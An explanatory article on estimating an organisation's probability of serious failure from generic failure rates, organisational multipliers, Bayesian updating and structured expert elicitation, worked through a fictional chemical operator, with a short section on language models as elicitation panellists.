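# Estimating an organisation's probability of serious failure with expert elicitation and Bayesian updating

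## What the method does and why it has two levels

An organisation's probability of serious failure is the chance that a particular company, plant or agency will have a specified kind of accident within a stated period. Engineers, regulators and insurers want such estimates for chemical works, reactors and offshore platforms, where one accident can kill many people and most operators have never had one. One method makes the estimate at two levels. Analysts first estimate how often a typical organisation doing the same activity fails, usually with the help of experts, and then raise or lower that figure according to how well the organisation in question is run. As years pass with or without an accident, they update the result using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

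### A clean record and an industry average

A fictional operator has five comparable chemical sites and complete records for the past eight years. A serious failure here means a release that forces people outside the site to evacuate, and two observers could agree afterwards on whether one had happened. Exposure, the amount of activity over which failures are counted, is measured in site-years, so five sites over eight years make 40 site-years. The operator has had no serious failures in that time.

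The operator has had no serious failures in 40 site-years, so dividing failures by exposure gives a rate of zero, which is not credible. A teaching example from the Institute for Defense Analyses (2016), an American research organisation, has the same problem. Two components are each tested ten times; one fails twice and the other never fails. Simple division gives them reliabilities of 0.8 and 1, so the calculation for a system that needs both assumes the second component cannot fail. Ten tests are far too few to show that, and 40 site-years are not many either. Even if the operator's true rate were one serious failure in every 13 site-years, it would have about a one-in-twenty chance of having none in 40.

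NASA guidance on failure rates gives two standard ways to estimate a rate when no failures have been recorded. The classical method assumes a third of a failure, which for the operator gives one failure per 120 site-years. The Bayesian method, for cases with little prior information, uses the Jeffreys prior, a starting assumption chosen to carry as little information as possible. When failures are counted over time, this prior has the effect of adding half a failure, which gives one per 80 site-years here. Both estimates depend only on the length of the record, so a chlorine store and a paint warehouse with equally long failure-free records would get the same estimate, as would a careful operator and a negligent one.

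An organisation with too few accidents of its own to estimate a failure rate can use data from its industry, which accumulates thousands of site-years and some accidents. However, as Williams and Hurst (1992) pointed out in *A Comparative Study of the Management Effectiveness*, an industry failure rate implies the same average for every site, whatever the quality of its safety management. To test how much that might matter, they compared two British companies with practically identical plant for storing chlorine and sulphur dioxide. Their assessors used an audit called MANAGER, which covers twelve areas such as maintenance, training and written procedures, without seeing either company's accident data. The audit produces a factor that ranges from 0.1 (best possible) to 100 (worst possible), with 1 as the average. One company scored about 0.9 and the other about 1.7.

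The companies then handed over their injury figures. As predicted, the worse-scoring company had the higher injury rate, with 12.5 injuries per thousand employees against 8.7 in 1986–87, and 8.0 against 5.9 in early 1991. Williams and Hurst took this as broad support for their predicted factor of two, though the gap in the injury rates is nearer 1.4. Two companies are a very small sample, and workplace injuries differ from a chlorine release. Basri's doctoral thesis, which used another audit called PRIMA, found a larger gap, about a factor of ten between the best and worst of three sites.

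### The two-level formula

The method keeps the industry's figure and adjusts it:

organisation's rate = generic rate × organisational multiplier

The generic rate is the expected number of serious failures per unit of exposure for a typical organisation doing the activity. It comes from a reference class, which is the set of organisations or activities that the analyst treats as comparable. Where few failures have been recorded, the rate comes largely from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people who know the subject. The organisational multiplier is based on organisational indicators, which are observable features of how the organisation is run, such as an audit score. A multiplier of 1 means the typical rate, 2 means twice that rate, and 0.5 means half of it.

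A multiplier of 1 represents an organisation with ordinary faults, not a faultless one. Hurst, Bellamy and Wright (1992) noted in *Research Models of Safety Management of Onshore Major Hazards* that generic rates already include the contributions of construction, maintenance, operation and management, in an unspecified mixture. The multipliers across a reference class must therefore average about 1, weighted by exposure. An analyst who gave every operator 0.5 would contradict the accident count from which the generic rate was calculated.

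Splitting the estimate in two is practical because the halves call for different knowledge. A specialist in pressure vessels can help estimate how often they burst without having visited the operator's sites, while an auditor who has spent two weeks there may not know how often vessels burst in general. The split also lets critics who think the final figure looks wrong dispute one half without disputing the other.

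This approach assumes that good or bad management scales the whole failure rate by one number. But failures can happen in several ways, and management affects some more than others. Of the 230 vessel failures that Hurst and his co-authors report on, 29% began as design faults that no adequate hazard study had caught, and better maintenance would have done little to prevent those. They therefore weighted each area of the audit by its share of past failures, so that the single multiplier is at least a sensible average.

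Another approach, the omega factor, adds an organisational part to a component's inherent failure rate instead of multiplying the rate as this method does. Ghosh and Apostolakis describe it in their 2005 review, *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety*. Its developers went through ten years of event reports on one type of reactor pump and attributed 75% of the failures to organisational causes such as weak procedures or training. If that share holds for a typical plant, perfect management would remove only three quarters of the failures, so the multiplier for those pumps could never fall below 0.25, let alone to 0.1, the bottom of the MANAGER scale. In practice the scale's extremes have hardly mattered, because the scores that Williams and Hurst report from about fifty audits ranged from 0.5 to 8.

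### From a rate to a probability

The formula gives a rate, but the question was about a probability. The two are close when failures are rare and differ when failures are common. For example, a courier firm may have a rate of three van accidents a year, but a probability cannot be greater than 1.

To convert one into the other, cut the period into many short slices. In each slice the chance of a failure is very nearly the rate times the length of the slice, and the chance of getting through the whole period is the product of the chances of getting through every slice. As the slices shrink, that product approaches exp(−rate × T), where T is the exposure in the period. What remains is the chance of at least one failure:

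probability of at least one serious failure = 1 − exp(−rate × T)

Suppose the generic rate for the operator's kind of site is one serious failure per 500 site-years, or 0.002 per site-year. Five sites over the next ten years give an exposure of 50 site-years. With a multiplier of 1, rate times exposure is 0.1 and the probability is 9.5%. With a multiplier of 10, the product is 1 and the probability is 63%. The multiplier belongs on the rate because applying it to the 9.5% would give 95% for a multiplier of 10 and an impossible 190% for a multiplier of 20.

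The conversion holds if the rate stays constant and one failure does not make the next more or less likely. Organisations do not fit either condition well. Ghosh and Apostolakis describe a cycle in which vigilance rises after an incident and fades over time, until complacency helps cause the next one. A multiplier from this year's audit may therefore be a poor guide to the operator in year eight of a ten-year forecast.

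### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

So far the operator's own 40 site-years have played no part. The product of generic rate and multiplier is only a starting point, and an uncertain one, because the experts are unsure of the first number and the auditors of the second. Analysts therefore express it as a probability distribution over possible failure rates. This distribution is the prior. After they have taken the observed record into account they have a second distribution, the posterior, and Bayes' rule is the step between them. For a set of hypotheses of which exactly one is true, a lecture from Sandia National Laboratories, the American weapons laboratory, gives the rule in this form:

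P(hypothesis | record) = P(record | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ P(record)

The vertical bar means "given". P(record) is the sum of P(record | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the updated probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the auditors cannot decide whether the operator is typical, with a multiplier of 1, or badly run, with a multiplier of 10, so they give each a 50% chance. The generic rate is still 0.002.

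| | Typical | Badly run |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per site-year | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Prior probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of 40 site-years without a serious failure | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Prior × chance | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Posterior probability | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The clean record moved the odds from even to about two to one in the operator's favour. Averaged over both hypotheses, the chance of at least one serious failure in the next 50 site-years drops from 36% to 27%. One failure in those 40 site-years would have had a much larger effect in the other direction, raising the probability of "badly run" from 50% to 83%.

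A clean record is weaker evidence when failures are rarer. If the generic rate were one in 5,000 site-years, the same eight years would raise the probability of "typical" from 50% to only 52%, since even a badly run operator would very probably have had no failure yet. This is usual for the worst accidents, where the posterior depends almost entirely on the prior, and therefore on the quality of the experts and the audit.

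An actual assessment uses a continuous range of rates instead of the two hypotheses, but the logic is the same. The width of the prior matters as much as its centre. If an analyst puts all the probability on a single rate, the estimate will stay the same however many accidents follow.

### Where the idea came from

The first level comes from nuclear engineering. A 1957 report for the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated the damage a large reactor accident could do, but did not try to estimate how likely one was. Many engineers thought a lack of data made the likelihood impossible to estimate, and in 1973 a task force of the Commission's own regulatory staff concluded that it would be impossible to produce a quantified risk assessment of the reactors then running. Two years later the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, produced one. It broke accidents down into chains of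 smaller failures, for which there were some data, and combined their probabilities. The technique became known as probabilistic risk assessment. Stan Kaplan described probability as "the science of handling the lack of data", according to his colleague Garrick, a consultant who helped build the field and told its history in *Nuclear News* in 2014.

Rasmussen's team had to assess a hundred American plants together. The need to assess a single plant arose when the Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned to close two reactors at Indian Point, near New York City. The owners of those reactors and of the Zion plant near Chicago commissioned studies of their own plants, which appeared in 1981 and 1982. Garrick directed both studies and so is not a neutral judge of their importance, but they did mark a change, because the analysts needed data and uncertainties specific to each reactor and its site.

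Risk calculations still left out management. Investigators of Three Mile Island (1979), Bhopal (1984), Chernobyl (1986) and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger (1986) all found human and organisational causes (Gajdosz, 2015, *The role of System Dynamics*). HEART, which the engineer Jerry Williams published in 1986, applied the two-level idea to individual workers. It starts from a nominal probability of error for each of nine types of task and multiplies it up for bad conditions. From the late 1980s researchers tried the same with whole organisations. Britain's Health and Safety Executive paid for such work, along with the Dutch housing ministry, because it advised local authorities on whether to allow houses and schools near hazardous sites and its risk calculations used generic rates. Hurst and his co-authors set out to adjust those rates using an audit of the site.

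Nuclear researchers followed with several schemes in the 1990s. A trial of one, WPAM, roughly doubled the estimated frequency of reactor core damage, because a single weak organisation can disable safety systems that the older models had treated as independent.

None of these schemes became standard. Baumont, Wahlström and colleagues (2000), in *Organisational factors*, a study for the European Commission, found that the results of organisational reviews often seemed to depend more on the review team than on the organisation under review. This is a problem for any method that uses a review's result as a multiplier. Five years later, Ghosh and Apostolakis had no doubt that organisation affects safety, but saw no consensus on how to include it in the calculation. Pence (2020), in *Theorizing and Quantifying Organizational and Social Factors in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, still calls such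 factors elusive. The multiplier remains disputed and rests on a few dozen audits, far less support than the half-century of engineering practice behind the generic rate.

Analysts could now apply the same method to developers of advanced AI, because these developers may cause serious harm and have almost no history from which to estimate how often. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends structured expert elicitation for AI risks, with analysts revising the estimates as incidents and test results come in.

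## Defining the failure and eliciting its generic rate

The operator's generic rate of 0.002 per site-year has so far been an assumption. To replace it with an estimate, an analyst decides what counts as a failure, looks for comparable sites with a longer record, and asks experts about whatever the record doesn't show. The first two steps get less attention than the third, although either can change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

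### Saying what counts as a failure

For the operator, a serious failure is a release that forces people outside the site to evacuate. This leaves unclear whether to count cases where firefighters clear a street as a precaution though no gas has crossed the fence, or where a school keeps its pupils indoors instead of sending them away. An expert who counts such cases will give a higher rate than one who doesn't, and the analyst may mistake the difference in definitions for a disagreement about risk. A tighter definition would be an order by the emergency services, within 24 hours of a release, that makes at least one person leave a building outside the fence.

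The failure rate depends heavily on how severe an event must be to count as failure. *Effect of Equipment Component Generic Frequency Data on Probability of Failure Calculations* (Tukenmez and Akinbingol, 2022) reproduces the American Petroleum Institute's figures for a process drum, a common kind of pressure vessel. A drum leaks, through a hole of any size, about once in 33,000 years of service and ruptures about once in 1.7 million. "Vessel failure" is therefore about fifty times as frequent when it includes small holes as when it means only rupture.

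Exposure also needs careful definition, because counting in site-years treats a site with two tanks like a site with forty. If most releases happen while tankers are unloading, the number of deliveries is a better measure. An operator that takes three times the usual number of deliveries has more chances to fail however well it is run, and an analyst who counts only site-years will wrongly blame its management for the extra failures.

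### The reference class

Every site belongs to many classes at once, and each class has its own failure rate. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. The operator's sites are chemical sites, sites that store liquefied toxic gas, and sites of a particular design and age. Suppose the records for those three classes looked like this:

| Reference class | Serious failures | Site-years | Rate per site-year | 95% interval |
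|---|---|---|---|---|
| All large chemical sites | 60 | 15,000 | 0.004 | 0.0031 to 0.0051 |
| Sites storing liquefied toxic gas | 4 | 4,000 | 0.001 | 0.0003 to 0.0026 |
| Same design and age | 0 | 250 | 0 | 0 to 0.015 |

The broadest class gives the most precise rate, but much of its data comes from plants that have little in common with the operator's. The narrowest class contains the most similar plants, but its rate is too uncertain to be of much use. The analyst can't use a statistical rule to choose the right class, because the intervals measure only chance variation within each class, not the error from choosing the wrong one. The analyst can, however, record the choice and show how much the estimate changes under the alternatives.

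Failure databases do not remove the problem. Tukenmez and Akinbingol calculated the yearly probability of failure for one propane and butane drum, in service since 1972, using generic frequencies from four sources and changing nothing else. The sources were the American Petroleum Institute (API), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the International Oil and Gas Producers Association (IOGP) and the Norwegian classification society DNV.

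| Source of generic frequency | Ruptures per million vessel-years | Calculated yearly probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| API | 0.6 | 0.10% |
| HSE | 2 | 0.18% |
| IOGP | 36 | 1.2% |
| DNV | 59 | 2.6% |

Tukenmez and Akinbingol put the largest difference between sources at 1,491%, but the probabilities they report differ by a factor of 25. For ruptures, the rarest and worst event, the sources differ by a factor of about 100. Some of this difference comes from the analysts' modelling. IOGP and DNV both rely on the HSE's register of hydrocarbon releases but fit different equations to it.

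The rate can also depend on how a single source classifies equipment. A Dutch government handbook gives a "process vessel" ten times the rate of sudden total release of a "pressure vessel". The API total is the same for drums, pumps, compressors and reactors, so it is less specific to drums than it looks.

Where a database exists, it is still the best place to start, because it can draw on counts of actual events. The analyst should check which plants and years it covers and whether its figures are counts. The figures in the Dutch handbook rest partly on expert opinion, so a panel that agrees with them may only be repeating what its members or their teachers told the compilers.

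### Splitting the event into parts

These databases count leaks, and the operator's analyst needs evacuations. A common solution is to split the event into a chain of parts that experts can judge separately:

evacuations per site-year = large leaks per site-year × chance that staff fail to stop the leak quickly × chance that the gas then reaches occupied buildings

With 0.05 large leaks per site-year and a chance of 0.2 at each of the other two steps, the product is 0.002 per site-year. None of the three inputs is very small. An engineer may have seen several large leaks in a career, drills show how often isolation valves fail to close, and weather records give the wind. Hardly anyone has seen enough evacuations to judge how often they happen.

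Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do the same for cyberattacks that use AI. They estimate the number of groups attacking, how many attempts each makes a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage per successful attack. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each part. A computer then draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to get a distribution for the total yearly damage.

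Uncertainty in the parts makes the product uncertain. An error factor is the ratio of an estimate's 95th percentile to its median. If each of the operator's three parts has an error factor of 2.5 and the errors are independent, the product has an error factor of about 5, because the squared logarithms of the error factors add up. If the experts are too optimistic about all three parts for the same reason, the errors multiply and the factor is nearer 16.

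Each probability in the chain must also assume that the earlier steps have happened. A storm that breaks a pipe may also cut power to the valves, so the valves are more likely to fail after such a leak than in a routine test. The chain also covers only the routes to failure that somebody thought of. If the model leaves out a lorry hitting a tank, for example, the total is too low. It is therefore worth asking part of the panel to estimate the overall rate directly and investigating any large gap between that estimate and the chain's total.

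### Choosing the experts and asking for percentiles

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies, all with small panels of between 4 and 21 members. A useful panel for the operator would include people who know storage vessels, emergency response and gas dispersion, and preferably some who disagree with each other. The operator's own safety manager knows the sites best but also has the most to lose from a high estimate.

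Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend a briefing document that explains the questions and how the analysts will evaluate the answers. They say a consent form can also ask about conflicts of interest. They strongly advise a dry run with one or two specialists, who comment on the wording and time the exercise. Specialists who help with the test questions cannot sit on the panel.

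Most expert surveys on AI catastrophe involve none of this, because the researcher sends a questionnaire to a long list of people. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) advises against such mailings when the aim is to measure uncertainty.

Analysts usually ask each expert for a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The expert thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below the 50th percentile, or median. The 5th and 95th percentiles enclose a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the true value is below it and a 5% chance that it is above. A single "best guess" leaves out the expert's uncertainty and is ambiguous, because one expert may give the most likely value and another the average.

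If a question covers too few cases, an expert can't express her uncertainty about a rare failure in whole numbers. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert who is asked how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. If her median is one, the only lower number she can give for her 5th percentile is zero. An expert asked how many of the operator's five sites will have a serious failure next year would have to answer zero for her 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile. If the analyst instead asks how many serious failures will occur in 10,000 site-years at similar sites, the same expert can answer 5, 20 and 80.

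### Why very small probabilities go wrong

Ordinary errors of judgement get worse when events are rare. One is anchoring, which means staying too close to the first number heard. Few people have a sense of whether one in 500 or one in 5,000 is reasonable, so a figure in the briefing can set the scale for the whole panel's estimates. Anchoring is hard to rule out even for large probabilities. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of successfully creating malware without a language model. The experts then estimated a 30 to 35% chance with the models available at the time. The models may have helped only a little, or the experts may have stayed close to 25% because they had been given that figure. The study cannot distinguish between these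 explanations because it had no second group with a different starting figure.

Overconfidence is better documented. Cooke and his colleagues reviewed answers from 530 experts, and about three quarters of the experts failed a statistical test of whether the truth fell inside their ranges as often as they had said. With small rates, it is easy to give too narrow a range without noticing. For example, "0.002, give or take 0.001" allows the true rate to be at most one and a half times the estimate, yet four respectable sources can differ by a factor of 25 over one drum.

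Another problem is that experts asked about tiny percentages often give 0% as their 5th percentile, which a continuous distribution with a lower limit of zero does not permit. According to Hanea and Nane, analysts usually fix this by adding a very small number, such as 10⁻⁸. This hardly matters on a scale from 0 to 100, but on the logarithmic scale that suits failure rates, it implies that the expert takes seriously a rate 200,000 times lower than 0.002.

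Answers also depend on how the question divides up the possibilities, because people tend to spread probability over the options they see. An expert asked whether corrosion, human error or "anything else" will cause the next release might give "anything else" a third. If the analyst splits that option into flooding, vehicle impact, sabotage and loss of power, the same expert may well give those four more than half in total. Answer brackets have a similar effect. An expert offered "one in 10, one in 100, one in 1,000, rarer" will probably give a higher rate than one whose list goes down to one in a million.

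Several question formats reduce these problems:

- asking for a count out of a large number of site-years instead of a decimal
- asking for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, so that the range does not grow outwards from a number the expert has already committed to
- offering powers of ten, or comparing the event with one whose frequency everyone knows
- giving two halves of the panel different breakdowns of the same event and comparing the totals

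Hanea and Nane recommend thinking in relative frequencies, but say only that it may sometimes help. Any format is difficult to test on events this rare, because at 0.002 per site-year, checking one expert's answer for a single site would take centuries. The practical substitute is to ask about the whole industry, for example how many serious releases 3,000 sites had last year, where the same rate implies about six.

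### Three ways to run a panel

In the three best-known procedures, experts first answer alone. The procedures differ in what happens next and in who or what combines their answers.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed the classical model, which weights experts by their past performance. Each expert answers the real questions and also seed questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, in exactly the same format as the real questions. When no answers will ever be known, schemes such as the Bayesian Truth Serum score experts against each other's answers.

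The calibration score measures whether the truth falls where the expert said it would. The three percentiles divide the possible answers to each question into four bins, which should catch the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst counts the share of true values in each bin and calculates

D = 2M × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where M is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share that fell in bin k, and pₖ is the share that should have. D is zero for a perfect match and grows as the two sets of shares move apart. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a D at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

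With ten seed questions, an expert gets the highest possible score, 0.83, when one true value falls below their 90% range, one falls above it, and four fall within it on each side of the median. An overconfident expert with three true values below the range, three above it, and two within it on each side of the median scores about 0.002.

An expert could do well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so there is also an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question the analyst sets a background range just wider than all the experts' answers and calculates

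information = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

where rₖ is the fraction of the background range that bin k takes up. On a background of 0 to 100, an expert who gives 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, having said nothing beyond the background. One who gives 5, 15 and 25 scores about 1.2. The analyst averages this over the questions. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude the calculation uses a logarithmic scale.

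An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, and experts below a calibration cut-off get no weight. The software chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. Calibration affects the weights much more than information does, because calibration scores vary by orders of magnitude within a panel while information scores vary by a small factor. In the example, the overconfident expert would get less than 1% of the weight in a two-person panel even with twice the other expert's information score. Often one or two experts get nearly all the weight.

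Giving one score so much influence is a worry when the score is imprecise. Hanea and Nane show that with only ten questions the chi-square distribution fits poorly, and they warn against reading much into differences such as 0.83 against 0.39. The test also assumes that seed questions are independent, which Calleo (2026) identified as another weakness in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. Analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years, so one unexpected event can push many answers into the same bin. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Three real panels had answered 18 to 21 related questions, which Calleo estimated were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones. An analyst who scored the operator's panel on chemical releases in ten successive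 years could easily make the same mistake of treating related questions as independent.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets experts talk to each other. They study the question and answer privately, see each other's answers and reasons, discuss them with a facilitator, and answer privately again. An answer usually has four parts, given in this order: the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best guess, and how sure the expert is that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguity and share evidence. The experts need not agree, because the analyst combines their second answers mathematically, often with equal weights.

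Murray and colleagues used IDEA in their malware study and allowed 15 minutes per question, with seven and a half for the first answer, five for discussion and two and a half for the revision. They invited twenty experts, of whom seven answered every question. Despite the discussion, two experts had misunderstood what they were estimating. Murray and colleagues excluded them after the workshop, which was a large loss for such a small panel.

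The Sheffield method (SHELF) ends with one distribution that the group agrees on. The experts again write down their own judgements first. A facilitator shows these judgements side by side, leads a discussion of the reasons for them, and asks the group what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The facilitator fits a curve to the answer and shows the group what it implies, such as the chance that the rate exceeds 0.01. The group then adjusts the curve until it is willing to accept it.

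The Sheffield method suits questions where the experts hold different pieces of the evidence, because averaging their answers cannot combine that evidence. It also depends heavily on the facilitator, and a senior or stubborn member can sway the whole group. IDEA limits that risk by keeping the final answers private. Cooke's model avoids it by combining individual answers with a formula, and it is the only one of the three that requires testing the experts on questions with known answers, called seed questions. Analysts also mix the methods, for example by adding seed questions to IDEA.

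### Does weighting by performance work?

Most of the evidence comes from Cooke and his colleagues, who have kept the data from professional studies since the model began. In 44 of the 45 studies up to 2006, the performance-weighted forecast scored higher than the equally weighted one. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison scored forecasts by calibration times information, the same formula that set the weights, and that it reused the same seed questions. Colson and Cooke found a similar result in 32 of their 33 later studies, and the same objections apply.

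A fairer test sets the weights using some seed questions and scores the forecast on others. The first such tests held out one question at a time. Robert Clemen did this for 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, then no significant difference across 40.

Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and he has a point. Suppose one expert says a coin has a 0.8 chance of landing heads and another says 0.2. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and their average of 0.5 is right. Removing one of the tails makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the combined forecast gives tails a chance of only 0.32. The test then scores that forecast on the tail it removed. Repeating this for all ten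 tosses makes a correct forecast look about a hundred times less likely than it is.

Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. When Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights doing better in at least 42 would be about one in five million.

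Cooke and his co-authors also checked whether experts differ in skill or only in luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times to create imaginary experts of equal skill. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if experts were equally skilled.

So the experts do differ, and performance-weighted forecasts usually score higher than equally weighted ones on Cooke's own measure. How much the weighting helps depends on what the analyst needs. On new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were somewhat less well calibrated, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54, but they scored higher overall because they were much more informative. Their medians were also more accurate, mostly because they came from pooling the experts' whole distributions. Averaging the experts' medians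 instead gave errors 1.46 times as large as an equally weighted pool and 1.65 times as large as a performance-weighted pool, so the equally weighted pool's errors were only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted pool's.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams and Wilson, 2020) cites three papers in which equal weights did about as well as performance-based weights or only slightly worse, though one of them is Lin and Cheng's analysis of the 40 studies. In Calleo's simulations, performance-based weights with an optimised cut-off did little or no better than equal weights on new questions, while those without a cut-off clearly beat equal weights. Calleo's correction for related questions did not improve the forecasts.

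For the failure rate of a hazardous site, a narrow distribution that misses the true value is worse than a wide one that contains it. An analyst with 15 good seed questions has reason to weight experts by performance, without a severe cut-off, while an analyst with only a few doubtful ones loses little by weighting everyone equally. Seed questions cover quantities that somebody could check soon afterwards, and nobody has shown that experts who do well on them are also good at estimating the rate of events that happen once in 500 site-years.

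### Language models as panellists

An expert panel is slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) say in *Scalable Delphi* that a typical three-round study takes three to four months. They tried replacing the experts with language models. They gave one model five personas, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst, and asked each for an estimate with reasons. In the full procedure, another instance of the model summarises the answers anonymously, and the personas then revise their estimates.

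To test accuracy, they hid one result at a time from three public tables of how well AI agents perform on cybersecurity tasks, and asked a panel of AI personas to predict it from the rest in a single round. Predictions by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. But each persona's range contained the true result only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the table. Like people, models appear to give ranges that are too narrow.

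Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts. GPT-5.1's answers to the malware questions from Murray and colleagues differed from those of one of the two human groups by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by almost 17. Both models' median estimates of the sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median.

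In a study of ransomware, the models' estimates of ransom size were oddly low because most of the personas had multiplied the amount victims pay by the share who pay, both of which were listed in the briefing. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning, then reworded the question and ran it again, which would have been much harder with a human panel.

The main difficulty in using personas to estimate a generic failure rate is that five personas on one model provide less independent evidence than five experts would. Personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by 0.5 after seeing the summary, while the same persona on different models still differed by 4.4. Agreement among personas is therefore very weak evidence that the answer is right. A panel of models from different developers would be better, and an analyst could use seed questions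 to weight them. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to groups of models in this way and reports that they help most when some of the models are unreliable. When all the models are strong, a simple average does about as well.

Lorenz and Fritz could check the accuracy of their panels only on success rates, with the model given a table of similar results. For a serious failure at a chemical site, there are no such rates to check against and no such table. At present a language model is more useful for finding ambiguous questions before the human panel meets, or as one extra opinion, than as a replacement for the panel.

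### The operator's generic rate

Three experts estimate the rate of serious failures at sites like the operator's. Their medians are 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.008 per site-year. The arithmetic mean of these medians is 0.0035, and the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.002.

The arithmetic mean is more sensitive to very high estimates, and the geometric mean to very low ones. If the highest estimate had been 0.08, the arithmetic mean would have risen to 0.0275 and the geometric mean only to 0.0043. If the lowest had been one in 20 million, the arithmetic mean would hardly have changed, but the geometric mean would have fallen to about 0.0001. The geometric mean treats "four times higher" and "four times lower" as equal disagreements, which suits rates that experts think of in powers of ten. However, a single expert who is sure the accident cannot happen can pull the geometric mean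 almost to zero.

Averaging the medians gives only the centre of the estimate. Suppose each expert's 95th percentile is three times the median and each 5th percentile is a third of it. Taking the geometric means of these percentiles as well would give a 90% range of 0.0007 to 0.006, which excludes the medians of two of the three experts. Cooke and his co-authors call this kind of averaging a severe mistake. In their example, one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, and averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a range that neither expert believes. Pooling the three experts' whole distributions with equal weights preserves their disagreement and gives a range of about 0.00025 to 0.016, an error factor of 8.

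The experts then meet, as in the Sheffield method. The one who said 0.008 had counted streets that firefighters cleared as a precaution, and the one who said 0.0005 had forgotten about tanker deliveries. After settling those points, they agree on a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of 0.002 and an error factor of 5. Its 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.0004 and 0.01, a range that still includes all three original medians.

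The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median:

mean = median × exp(σ² / 2), where σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

Here σ is 0.98 and the mean is 0.0032. The mean is higher than the median because rates far above the median raise the average more than rates far below it lower it. The expected number of failures over the next 50 site-years is therefore 0.16 rather than 0.1. Averaged over the whole distribution, the chance of at least one failure is about 13.5%, compared with 9.5% when the rate was exactly 0.002.

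The error factor of 5 is justified only if the discussion cleared up real misunderstandings and didn't merely pressure the two outliers into agreeing. A cautious analyst would repeat the calculation with the factor of 8 from the unreconciled answers, which leaves the median unchanged and raises the mean to 0.0044.

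## Turning organisational indicators into a multiplier

The operator's generic rate, with a median of 0.002 serious failures per site-year and an error factor of 5, describes a typical site of its kind. To find out whether the operator is typical, its analyst sends auditors to the five sites. The auditors take notes on overdue maintenance, training records and out-of-date procedures. The analyst then has to turn these notes into one number that can multiply a failure rate. Pence and Mohaghegh (2020), in *A Discourse on the Incorporation of Organizational Factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, identify four open questions about how to do this.

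### From audit to multiplier

In most schemes, the analyst chooses some factors, rates the organisation on each, weights the factors by how much they affect failures, and converts the weighted total into a multiplier. Suppose the operator's analyst uses four factors and rates each from 0 (the worst possible) to 100 (the best possible), with 50 as the industry average.

| Factor | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
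|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 0.4 | 20 | 8 |
| Training | 0.2 | 50 | 10 |
| Written procedures | 0.2 | 40 | 8 |
| Emergency drills | 0.2 | 45 | 9 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 35 |

Every step requires judgement. A short list of factors may miss the one that matters, while a long list will probably count the same weakness twice under different names. Ratings will vary between auditors unless they have a written description of what a 20 or a 50 looks like. Converting the score into a multiplier is the hardest step to justify, because a score of 35 is compatible with a failure rate 10% above the average or ten times the average, and only evidence about failures could settle which.

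### API RP 581: one factor for a whole refinery

The American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice for planning inspections, API RP 581, has the simplest conversion. Cenosco's *RBI 581 Methodology* (2024), a handbook for software that applies the method, gives this formula for a vessel or pipe:

probability of failure = generic failure frequency × management systems factor × damage factor

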